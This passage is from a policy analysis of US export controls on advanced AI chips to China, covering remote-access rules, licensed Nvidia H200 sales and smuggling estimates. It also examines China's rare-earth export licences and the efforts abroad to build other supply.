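This is far too little to train a leading model, but a Chinese company could repeat DeepSeek's final training run on rented chips and stay below the threshold. That run used 2.8 million chip-hours, which would take about 3,700 hours, or five months, on 760 chips. The company would need more time or more chips for the experiments that come before the final run.

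An operator might try to avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several sites, so BIS adds together the computing power at "linked" data centres. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 300 H100s at each of three sites. Each site then provides 300 × 15,800 = 4.74 million TPP.

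| How the sites are connected | TPP counted together | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| All three separate | 4.74 million at each site | No |
| Two linked, one separate | 9.48 million and 4.74 million | No |
| All three linked | 14.22 million | Yes |

Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. If an operator goes further and cuts the links between sites, the customer can no longer use them as one large cluster. That matters a great deal for training but much less for inference, because a company can run a separate copy of a finished model at each site and send each user to whichever copy is free. The threshold therefore restricts training large models more than running them.

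It also depends on the operator knowing who its customers are. A Chinese company could rent through a front company in a third country, much as Huawei obtained dies through Sophgo. The operator has more information than a chip seller, since it deals with the customer every month and can see how much computing they use. But it also earns money from every hour they rent.

### The five added countries and the foundry changes

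The rule separately requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the buyer is. BIS describes these countries as presenting a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt, as long as BIS receives the required monthly reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties such as import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

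The same document formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The United States now has a list of countries, to which it added five, instead of a worldwide licence with caps. There are no quantity limits, so a lot depends on how strictly officials judge each application. Supporters of the Diffusion Rule objected that narrower controls let smugglers move to countries that aren't covered, and the same objection applies to the list. India, one of the countries through which C4ADS traced restricted chips on their way to China, is not among the five, and a smuggler who finds Malaysia too difficult may well try India next. BIS can add India to the list, but only after someone notices the diversion.

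For most of Southeast Asia's cloud industry, the condition on renting to Chinese companies may matter more than the country list. Singapore's ministries said they were reviewing the rule and looking for ways to give legitimate businesses "trusted access" to advanced chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). An analyst quoted in the article expects serving both American and Chinese partners to get steadily harder for the region's companies. Cooperation from these governments is itself a safeguard, but BIS is only now discussing the licence's scope with them, after imposing it on them.

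The foundry provisions build on the January 2025 presumption that an advanced chip exceeds the performance threshold unless someone shows otherwise. BIS has now reduced the ways to rebut that presumption for unapproved chip designers that are based, or have a parent company, in countries where advanced chips require a licence. This affects designers in the five added countries. BIS says it wants oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries to make their own chips. The two changes support each other, because a Chinese firm that lost its rented chips might otherwise have turned to a designer in Singapore.

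Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier data-centre projects that served Chinese customers remotely were lawful. For years the agency had said that such rentals were outside its rules. Operators who relied on that may now worry about old contracts as well as new ones, and those who fear punishment for past conduct have less reason to volunteer information about it.

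### Three kinds of haste

The Diffusion Rule gave firms four months to prepare, so it was not rapid in the ordinary sense, but its timing at the end of an administration was hurried. Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) places it among a series of rules from the final weeks of the Biden administration and the first days of its successor. Officials who had not chosen the rule were left with almost all the work of carrying it out, from vetting operators to persuading allies.

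| Measure | Time to comply | Effects on record | Effects nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | About four months | Protests from industry and allies | Imports that buyers brought forward to beat the deadline |
| Withdrawal, May 2025 | None needed | Doubt about sales to Chinese-owned firms abroad | Chips that those firms bought because of the doubt |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | None for most new shipments, 90 days for existing data centres | Government reviews and a warning from China | Changes in renting, smuggling and licensed sales |

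The withdrawal is the clearest case of avoidable harm from haste. The compliance deadline was two days away, but BIS could have postponed it while writing a replacement, or announced with the withdrawal that the 2023 requirement still applied. The guidance that eventually confirmed this is about a page long, and issuing it in May 2025 would have taken almost no effort. However, the only documented harm is confusion, and there is no reliable evidence yet that a large number of chips reached Chinese-owned buyers as a result.

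Delay probably did more damage than speed in the case of remote access. Chinese companies could rent controlled chips lawfully for four years after the first chip rule, and BIS already knew this, having said so in its own opinion. A few months of consultation in 2023 would have been worthwhile to close the route three years sooner. By November 2026, Chinese companies and Southeast Asian operators had built businesses on it, so closing it abruptly was bound to be more disruptive.

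Critics of haste can still point to the risk of smuggling. Chinese companies that lose their rented chips will want to replace them, and some may turn to smugglers, as some buyers apparently did after the H20 ban. If the rule pushes much of the demand into the black market, the American government could lose track of computing power that it could previously find and that a data-centre owner could have switched off. But a company that rented tens of thousands of chips would struggle to smuggle in as many, so its total computing power would probably fall.

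China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the release but did not say what they would be, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Existing data centres are still within their 90-day period. The rule's effect will be hard to measure even after February because, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) points out, BIS did not say how much computing power Chinese companies were renting when it acted.

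## Licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China

In 2026 Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H200 under an American licence, as an alternative to renting chips abroad. President Trump agreed to the sales in December 2025 after intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). In return, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 25% of the proceeds. The H200 dates from 2023 and is a generation older than the Blackwells. It has the same processing power as the H100 but faster memory, and more than six times the processing power of the H20.

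The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on publication, on 15 January 2026, with no comment period. The easing was rapid, but it came with more written safeguards than any earlier step towards selling chips to China. Officials would judge each application case by case instead of presuming denial, provided the exporter supplied a set of certifications.

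The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China have to pass through the United States, where the government collects its 25% as a tariff, according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026). Officials still presume denial of licences for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. Alibaba could therefore get a licence for a data centre in China but probably not for one in Malaysia.

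### The ceiling and the 50% cap

A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is under both limits, but the B200's TPP is far above the limit.

The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Exports to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States. The cap applies to each product separately and counts every shipment since the product's launch. If Nvidia had shipped 1.2 million H200s to American users, it could export up to 600,000. Nvidia could no longer use its earlier workaround of designing chips only for China, like the H800 and H20, because a chip with no American sales would have a cap of zero.

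The cap is less useful as a limit on China's computing power, because it grows with American sales and has no fixed maximum. It also does not affect who gets the chips.

### Who checks each condition

| Condition | Who vouches for it | Evidence BIS receives |
|---|---|---|
| Performance below the ceiling | An independent American laboratory | Tests on a sample that the laboratory picks from each batch |
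| Product already on sale in the United States | The exporter | Its count of units shipped to American customers |
| No delay to American orders and no loss of factory capacity for American users | The exporter | Its own supply data |
| Exports within the 50% cap | The exporter | Its own sales data |
| No military, intelligence or weapons use, and no buyer or remote user on the Entity List | The exporter | Its confirmation, which officials can compare with what they know |
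| Screening of remote users | The buyer, through the exporter | A description of the buyer's procedures |
| Disclosure of remote users from China, Macau and six other countries | The buyer, through the exporter | A list of names |
| No transfer of model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users | The buyer, through the exporter | The exporter's word that it has verified this |
| Secure premises | The exporter | A written description |

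The laboratory is the only independent checker the rule requires. It must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the sale. Its tests would catch Blackwells labelled as H200s, but they can't show who will use the chips.

BIS says it will routinely confirm the other certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate". The rule sets no schedule for inspections after delivery and requires no location checks, although BIS can add conditions to a licence. Visits to buyers in China still need MOFCOM's cooperation.

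### What BIS approved

Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had sought. The figures come from records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released, as reported in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD among the approvals.

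All four companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though Inquisitr notes that some approved buyers were added only after BIS had cleared their licences. The January rule bars companies on the Entity List and "military end users", which the export regulations define separately from the Pentagon's list. The rule does not mention that list, so a company on it can still qualify.

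BIS may have hurried the reviews. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three anonymous sources in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. BIS had not approved most of the chips that companies wanted, but this does not show that reviewers were strict, because the unapproved applications may have been pending.

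### An empty office in Beijing

One approved company was New Matrix, which was to assemble H200s into AI servers. When New York Times reporters visited its listed address in a Beijing industrial park, they found it empty, with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list the company, and the property managers had no record of it. *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), The Business Times' republication of their report, says New Matrix was 17 months old and that its owners had ties to a private equity fund on an American trade blacklist. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, names the fund as Wise Road, which BIS put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the New York Times that New Matrix might be a front for companies associated with the fund.

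A BIS spokesman said the agency carefully reviews every application for national security risks. He added that it had imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. His statement does not explain why New Matrix passed. New Matrix did not respond to the reporters.

The report is good evidence of weak review, because a visit to the address would have raised the same questions before approval. But the report doesn't prove diversion. New Matrix may have premises elsewhere, ties between shareholders do not put a company on the Entity List, and nobody has reported how many chips it was to handle or whether it received any. The rule may also have a gap, because it requires a description of security at the final buyer's premises, and an assembler that passes servers on to someone else may not count as the final buyer.

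Maginfra, another approved company, was also a doubtful case. In September the newspaper had found an apparently unused office there, and analysts link the company to the blacklisted server maker Inspur. BIS had cleared roughly two dozen companies to buy or handle H200s.

### What reached the mainland

Very few of the approved chips have reached the mainland. As of mid-May, Chinese companies had bought no H200s, according to Brookings. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Reuters, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). In November Grunewald estimated that about 40,000 had entered the mainland since the December decision. This is one analyst's estimate,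 but it is consistent with the reported deliveries. Those 40,000 chips would be less than 5% of the approved total, and Megaspeed alone imported more than three times as many Nvidia chips into Southeast Asia.

The main obstacle was the Chinese government, which also requires a licence to import each batch. Zafar (2026) reports in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* that in July the government was considering letting in about 200,000 H200s, less than half of what Chinese companies had requested. James (2026) explains in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing was also suspicious of the route through the United States, according to Particle News (2026).

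By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If Kessler's July statement was accurate, nearly all of them had arrived within four months. Their owners have few options. Hong Kong can't supply enough power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Moving them to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia would require an American licence, and officials review those applications with a presumption of denial.

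In mid-November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive since Huang's exit, said the company had stopped selling licensed H200-generation chips to China.

### Would legal sales displace smuggling?

Supporters of the sales argue that legal supply lowers smugglers' margins, because fewer buyers will pay a premium if an authorised dealer sells a similar chip with technical support. Black-market demand fell in July 2025, when Nvidia expected to resume H20 sales, which is some evidence for this argument.

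In 2026, by contrast, prices rose. In late October a seller in mainland China quoted about three times the year-earlier price for a server with eight H200s, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). The quote was not a confirmed sale, but that month a university's purchasing records listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or roughly $60,000. Universities in C4ADS's records had paid about half as much per chip, though for a mix of models.

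China let in too few legal chips for these prices to refute the argument. The prices do show that an American licence lowers the smuggler's margin only if the Chinese government cooperates. The 25% charge also makes legal chips less likely to displace smuggled ones, since smugglers do not pay it.

A better test is to assume that every approved chip had arrived. Counting each as one H100e gives a total of about 880,000 H100e, which is approximate because some are AMD chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 is 480,000 H100e. Even if legal sales had ended smuggling, China would have received about 400,000 H100e more than smugglers had supplied the year before. The drop in smuggling could exceed the legal sales only if smuggling had been near the top of Epoch's range, 1.3 million H100e, and then fell by more than two-thirds.

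Licensed sales would probably not end smuggling, because the H200 is a poor substitute for a smuggled B200 in training large models. The 40,000 H200s that did arrive must have had little effect on smugglers. If each had replaced a smuggled H100 equivalent, smuggling would have fallen by about a twelfth from its 2025 level, and total supply would not have changed.

Replacing smuggled chips with licensed ones could still be worthwhile if the aim is to keep chips from particular military users. BIS knows the first buyer of a licensed chip and can refuse that buyer's next application, which it cannot do with a smuggler's customers.

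### Dependence and research money

Supporters also say that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American products and pay for Nvidia's research. Brookings warns against jeopardising American companies' lead in world markets to hold China back technologically. The Chinese government apparently takes the risk of dependence seriously, since it kept out chips that its own companies wanted. But it can also prevent dependence by admitting only as many chips as it needs until Chinese substitutes improve. Some Biden-era officials similarly told the New York Times that Nvidia's chips could help China's AI companies buy time while Chinese chipmakers catch up, Meaghan Tobin reported. Epoch's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, so 40,000 H200s would add only 2%, too little to make the country dependent.

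The research argument has even less support so far. H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in July 2026, according to AiSeek. Nvidia would earn far more if China opened its market, but it does not currently rely on these sales to fund its research.

### Total access and conditions on paper

Opponents argue that licensed sales increase China's total computing power, and at the approved volume they would. About 880,000 H100 equivalents would have raised the country's capacity at the end of 2025 by more than 40%. The increase has been small so far, mainly because China's import limits held back most of the approved chips, and the American conditions did little to reduce it.

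The other objection is that the United States cannot enforce the licence conditions inside China. The bar on military use depends mainly on the buyer's honesty. Tencent and Alibaba rent computing power to many customers, and a military institute could sign up through a front company. BIS would see the buyer's screening procedures and its list of expected users, but it could not monitor who logs in. A former China director at the White House National Security Council doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing enough to ensure that buyers follow the licence terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

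Nvidia replies that it "makes no sense" for China's military to depend on American technology. But an analysis of six years of procurement records suggests that the military has openly tried to get restricted American chips, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). Tenders are evidence of demand rather than delivery, though C4ADS found completed purchases by institutions with defence ties.

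The conditions have some deterrent value because BIS can still punish exporters and cut off buyers, but how much depends on whether it investigates. In 2025 dozens of Commerce Department investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China almost stopped, according to a CBS News report quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). Investigators complained of interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others, and began passing cases to the FBI.

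The chips in Hong Kong may be the first serious test. High mainland prices give their owners a strong reason to sell some to buyers BIS never reviewed. If Beijing instead lets them all in, the mainland would receive 15 times as many H200s as it has received so far, and BIS would have to monitor them using conditions it has barely tried.

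## China's rare-earth controls and the rush to build other supply

The Chinese government kept most of the licensed H200s out of the mainland, and it also restricts exports. In April 2025 it began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths, and some foreign carmakers soon stopped production because they lacked magnets. China had restricted rare-earth exports once before, around 2010. That episode is over, so its results are easier to judge.

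### The quotas of 2010

In 2010 China cut its rare-earth export quota by 40%, raising fears of shortage in the countries that relied on its supply, according to Gavin's *China's Growing Conflict with the WTO* (2013). World prices rose sharply, in some cases tenfold, according to a news report reprinted in Macmillan's *China Ends Rare-Earth Minerals Export Quotas*. The new quota was 30,258 tonnes, so the old one must have been about 50,000 tonnes (30,258 ÷ 0.6), and the cut removed roughly 20,000 tonnes of legal exports.

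Smugglers supplied at least some of the difference. Montgomery, writing for Rare Earth Investing News, put illegal exports at more than 40,000 tonnes, which is more than the quota. A commentary in Worldcrunch put them at more than 30,000 tons in one year. These figures are rough, and Montgomery concedes that the true numbers may never be known. Kazunori Fukuda, a deputy director at Japan's trade ministry, hinted to Montgomery that Japan was receiving more than the quotas allowed. If it really received only that amount, he said, "we would be even more worried than we already are".

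Worldcrunch explains that the quotas encouraged illegal trade by raising the price abroad without reducing what Chinese mines could produce. The same material was therefore worth much more outside the country than inside it. Some holders of export licences sold them illegally, and other traders smuggled. A cut announced a year ahead would have opened the same price gap. The mistake was to cap exports without controlling production, and the speed of the cut probably contributed little to the illegal trade.

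The legal challenge was slow. The United States complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in March 2012, and the European Union and Japan brought parallel cases. China said its quotas conserved a scarce resource and its export duties protected the environment. According to USTR's *Measures Related to the Exportation of Rare Earths, Tungsten and Molybdenum*, a WTO panel rejected both defences in March 2014, and the appeal judges upheld the main findings that August. China dropped the quotas in January 2015, but by then they mattered much less because prices had already fallen. Mining Weekly's *WTO takes China to task on rare earths export restrictions* noted when the panel ruled that prices were close to their level before the 2008 downturn.

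High prices had meanwhile financed new supply. The American company Molycorp revived the Mountain Pass mine in California, and Japanese organisations invested in Lynas, which mines in Western Australia and separates the elements in Malaysia. When prices fell, Molycorp could not compete and went bankrupt in June 2015. Lynas survived, and Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from about 90% in 2010 to between 60% and 70% by late 2025. The quotas therefore reduced China's share of the market, but mines that depended on high prices could fail when prices fell.

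### Seven elements, with no notice

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) took effect the same day. Officials decide licence applications case by case, and the announcement sets no quota.

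The licences cover metals, alloys, oxides and other compounds, as well as magnets that contain samarium, terbium or dysprosium. Magnet makers add small amounts of terbium or dysprosium to neodymium magnets to help them keep their strength in hot motors. A neodymium magnet without these additives needs no licence. But customs officers can question any declaration they doubt, and they hold the goods until they have an answer, so shipments of uncontrolled magnets can also be delayed.

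MOFCOM later exempted electronic components and products made from controlled magnets, according to Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls*. The exemption spares a lot of ordinary trade, but it may also let buyers avoid the licence requirement by importing finished components and removing the magnets, much as smugglers apparently did with high-bandwidth memory.

The exemption does not seem to protect everyone who exports products containing magnets. In May 2026 Chinese authorities detained two employees of the Japanese company Fuji Electric on suspicion of illegally exporting motors and other products containing rare-earth magnets, and later arrested them. *中國對日稀土出口上半年驟降51%，鏑鋱出口量歸零* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik that relays the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, also reports that China has since detained other Japanese citizens, including company executives, on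 similar suspicions. One possible explanation is that motors do not count as electronic products.

### Foreign goods with traces of Chinese material

On 9 October 2025, shortly after the American Affiliates Rule, MOFCOM announced a much broader set of controls. One notice added five more elements: holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium. Others covered industrial diamonds, battery materials, know-how, and the equipment and chemicals used to process rare earths.

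The most unusual was MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), which applied to companies outside China. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes it as China's first control of this kind and compares it to American rules, including the foreign direct product rule that BIS uses for chips. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export any of the following from one foreign country to another:

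- listed rare-earth materials that came from China
- magnets, magnet parts and certain coating materials made abroad, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value
- listed items made abroad with Chinese rare earths and Chinese mining, refining or magnet-making technology

Suppose a Japanese company makes a $200 motor containing 50 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium. The dysprosium is 0.25% of the motor's value, so the company would need MOFCOM's permission to sell the motor to Germany. If a Japanese carmaker puts 20 of these motors into a $30,000 car, the dysprosium is worth $10, or 0.03% of the car's value, and the car needs no licence. The threshold is so low that most parts with a controlled magnet exceed it, but many expensive finished products would not.

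The notice also included a safeguard that American chip licences lack. Each seller had to give the next buyer a declaration stating how much Chinese rare earth the product contained and that re-exporting it needed a licence. The buyer had to do the same for its customers, so the obligation would follow the material through every sale if companies complied. MOFCOM had no inspectors in foreign factories to check the declarations, although it could threaten to cut off supplies to a company that lied. Even honest companies would have had difficulties. Squire Patton Boggs' *China Expands Export Control on Rare Earth Minerals and More* points out that it was unclear whether a sale within one foreign country counted as an export.

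China suspended the October notices in November, after a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping. The part of Notice 61 that covered re-exports of Chinese material had been in force for four weeks, and the other two parts had not taken effect.

### What is in force now

On 9 November 2026, a day before its suspension of new rare-earth controls was due to end, MOFCOM extended it by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Two weeks later, it did the same with its suspension of a 2024 ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the April 2025 licence requirements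 were never part of the truce.

| Chinese measure | Start date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on dual-use sales to US military users | 3 December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | 3 December 2024 | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths | 4 April 2025 | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths, processing equipment, know-how and battery materials | 8 November 2025 (planned) | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
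| Licences for foreign goods with Chinese rare earths | 9 October and 1 December 2025 (second date planned) | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use sales to Japanese military users | January 2026 | In force |

The suspensions give buyers more warning than any American chip rule did. A company that uses holmium or antimony has had more than a year to build up stocks, and it knows the exact date the controls may return. If China later tries to use these controls to cause a shortage, the long truce will have made them less effective. The April licence requirements were more effective because buyers had no time to stock up and had to wait while MOFCOM processed their suppliers' applications.

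### Prices and missing shipments

Prices outside China show how scarce the licensed elements became. Yttrium at one point cost about 140 times as much as before the April licences, a far larger rise than the tenfold increases of the quota years. Dysprosium and terbium cost four to five times as much. The figures are from the price-reporting firm Argus, as relayed by Reuters and 杨 (2026) in *日媒算计：今年上半年，日本关键稀土进口暴跌八成*, a report in China's Global Times.

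Three articles report trade figures from the Japanese and Chinese authorities: Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026), News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July* and China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026).

| Trade | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's imports of dysprosium-iron alloy | First half of 2026, compared with 2024 | −82%, to 13 tonnes | Global Times |
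| Japan's imports of yttrium oxide | First half of 2026, compared with 2024 | −74%, to 204 tonnes | Global Times |
| China's exports of the seven licensed elements to Japan | First half of 2026, compared with 2025 | −51% | Global Times |
| China's exports of rare-earth magnets to Japan | July 2026, compared with July 2025 | −52.2%, to 111 tonnes | News On Japan |
| China's exports of rare-earth magnets to the world | July 2026, compared with July 2025 | −3.6% | News On Japan |
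| China's exports of rare earths and related products to the US | June 2026, compared with June 2025 | −49%, to 1,700 tonnes | China Daily |
| The same exports to the Netherlands | June 2026, compared with June 2025 | +121.4%, to 1,400 tonnes | China Daily |

The comparisons with 2024 are the most useful, because the licences were already holding back exports for much of the first half of 2025. The 51% fall is measured from that reduced level, so it understates the total effect on Japan.

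Japan has suffered far more than other buyers. China's total magnet exports barely fell in July 2026, but its exports to Japan halved. The likely cause is a separate dispute. In January MOFCOM banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users and to anyone else who might help strengthen Japan's armed forces. Almost any large Japanese manufacturer could fall into the second group, and officials can refuse or delay a licence while they investigate.

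Shortages also seem to have spread beyond the licensed elements. In a survey by the Japanese supply-chain company Resilire, 74% of respondents reported difficulty buying neodymium, more than for any other rare earth, although it was not one of the seven. Some respondents may have meant neodymium magnets containing dysprosium, which do need a licence. Others may have faced customs delays or hoarding by other buyers.

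The evidence on licence delays is weaker. MOFCOM said in June 2025 that it had approved "a certain number" of applications, which does not show how many it had refused or how long it took. That December it rejected complaints from the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, saying it had approved all compliant civilian applications on time. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because MOFCOM decides which applications are compliant. The factory stoppages of 2025 are better evidence that approvals came too slowly for some civilian buyers, though they do not show how long a typical application took.

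### Minerals through third countries

Traders can evade a ban on selling antimony to the United States the same way they can evade a ban on selling chips to China. A Chinese producer can sell to a company in a third country, which then sells to an American buyer. Reuters reported in 2025 that unusually large amounts of antimony were reaching the United States from Thailand and Mexico, neither of which mines much of it.

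As with smuggled chips, the importing country has no reason to stop the trade, and an American company breaks no American law by buying Chinese antimony through Thailand. Metals are also harder to trace than chips. A server has serial numbers, but a refiner can melt antimony from two countries together and sell it as a local product.

China tried to discourage this trade through the 2024 notice. Pillsbury explains that anyone, in any country, who passes restricted Chinese goods to the United States in breach of the notice is liable under Chinese law. The threat is serious for a trader who travels to China or buys there regularly, but much less so for a company with no staff or suppliers in the country. While the ban on civilian sales is suspended, this liability covers only sales for American military use.

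Traders may also be redirecting Chinese rare earths through the Netherlands to American and Japanese buyers. In June 2026 China's rare-earth exports to the United States and Japan were down by about 2,900 tonnes in total from a year earlier, while those to the Netherlands were up by about 770 tonnes. Even if traders had redirected the entire Dutch increase to these buyers, it would have replaced only about a quarter of the loss. They probably redirected much less, because Rotterdam is a main port of entry for goods bound for Germany and other parts of Europe. The figures also cover only one month and include elements that need no licence.

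A better test would compare what China records as exports to a third country with what that country then sells to the United States, much as Juniewicz did for servers sent through Malaysia. Without such a comparison for each mineral, there is no estimate of diverted minerals to compare with Epoch AI's estimate for chips. The price increases suggest a large incentive to divert minerals. In the quota years, a smaller increase was enough to support illegal exports of tens of thousands of tonnes. But China's enforcement was much weaker then, and the arrests at Fuji Electric show how strictly it now enforces its controls.

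### Non-proliferation or leverage

Chinese officials present the licences as a non-proliferation measure. They argue that rare earths have both civilian and military uses and that many countries license such goods. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) says that its controls fulfil international obligations and that lawful civilian trade can continue under licence.

Parts of the record support them. Samarium-cobalt magnets and dysprosium are used in missiles. Under Notice 61, officials would in principle have refused exports for foreign armed forces, weapons of mass destruction and terrorism. They would have judged exports for advanced chips and militarily useful AI case by case, and the notice exempted humanitarian emergencies. MOFCOM kept its ban on sales to American military users when it suspended the wider ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, according to Global Times' *China extends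 suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A government interested only in bargaining might have traded away both bans. In February 2026 MOFCOM put 20 Japanese organisations, including the carmaker Subaru, on a watch list because it could not verify who would use the goods or for what. BIS takes similar steps against buyers it cannot check.

The timing suggests that the controls were a bargaining measure rather than a security measure. China introduced the April licences two days after American tariffs. The October 2025 notices came just before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi, and Baskaran (2025) argued at the time, in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, that they strengthened China's position for the meeting. China then suspended them in November as part of a trade deal, although lower tariffs would not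 reduce any security risk from selling europium to foreigners. Zhou Mi, a senior research fellow at an academy for trade research in Beijing, told the Global Times that the latest suspension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility" in the talks with Washington, which is a more natural reason to relax a bargaining measure than a weapons control.

Individual licences have also become part of the bargaining. In October 2026 a MOFCOM spokesman said China was ready to keep easing the approval of rare-earth licences for Europe, and that it hoped Europe would help resolve licence cases involving Chinese organisations in return. Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026) reports both in the same sentence. Unnamed sources told Nikkei that China still approves some licences for Japan because it wants to keep Japanese companies from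 leaving its supply chain altogether and wants them to impress the value of good relations on their government. The sources may be wrong about China's motives, but their account is consistent with the trend in exports to Japan, which fell sharply but did not stop.

China's licences probably serve both non-proliferation and bargaining. The ban on military users is a real attempt to keep Chinese materials out of foreign weapons. The broad licensing of civilian trade helps China's bargaining position much more than it helps non-proliferation, because the armed forces it mainly affects already have the weapons in question. American policy is open to a similar objection, since Washington has lifted chip restrictions in return for 25% of the proceeds.

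### The hurried response abroad

Countries that rely on China have responded by paying for mines and factories that private investors would not build alone. The US government has backed MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass, and USA Rare Earth, which is building a magnet factory in Oklahoma. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to become MP Materials' largest shareholder and to guarantee a minimum price for its magnet metals for ten years.

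A guaranteed price protects a mine from the kind of price fall that ruined Molycorp. If China approves more export licences and the market price drops below the guaranteed one, the government backing the mine pays the difference and the mine stays open. China would then have less to gain from flooding the market, although taxpayers carry a cost that could last for years.

A typical mine takes nine years to reach production, which extra money can do little to shorten, and refining is usually the harder part. Argus expects some expansion projects involving Japan to ease the shortage by 2027 or 2028, though an analyst quoted by the Global Times doubts they will go smoothly. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wants industrial-scale trials of seabed mining near the island of Minamitorishima to start in 2027, and the trading house Sojitz hopes to develop new mines in Southeast Asia with Lynas,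 杨 reports. These trials and planned mines will not make up for the shortfall of about 59 tonnes in Japan's dysprosium alloy imports in the first half of 2026.

China has also made the new projects harder. On 22 June 2026 MOFCOM barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, and forbade anyone abroad to pass them such goods from China. SMM's *China Hits Back*, an analysis by a Chinese metals-market service, argues that this hits the weakest point of American supply, because both companies still need Chinese processing materials and expertise. According to SMM, the Oklahoma factory will not start production until 2028. The dependence is plausible, but SMM takes China's side throughout and may overstate the immediate effect, because the ban covers only dual-use goods and China has suspended the October notice that would have added rare-earth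 furnaces and separation chemicals to that category. The listing could do much more damage if the suspension ends on 10 January.

In July 2026 Washington moved to limit key materials from China and some other countries in defence supply chains, according to CNA's *US seeks to limit key materials from China* (2026). It wants to end the Pentagon's dependence on Chinese rare earths, which Beijing also wants to keep out of American weapons.

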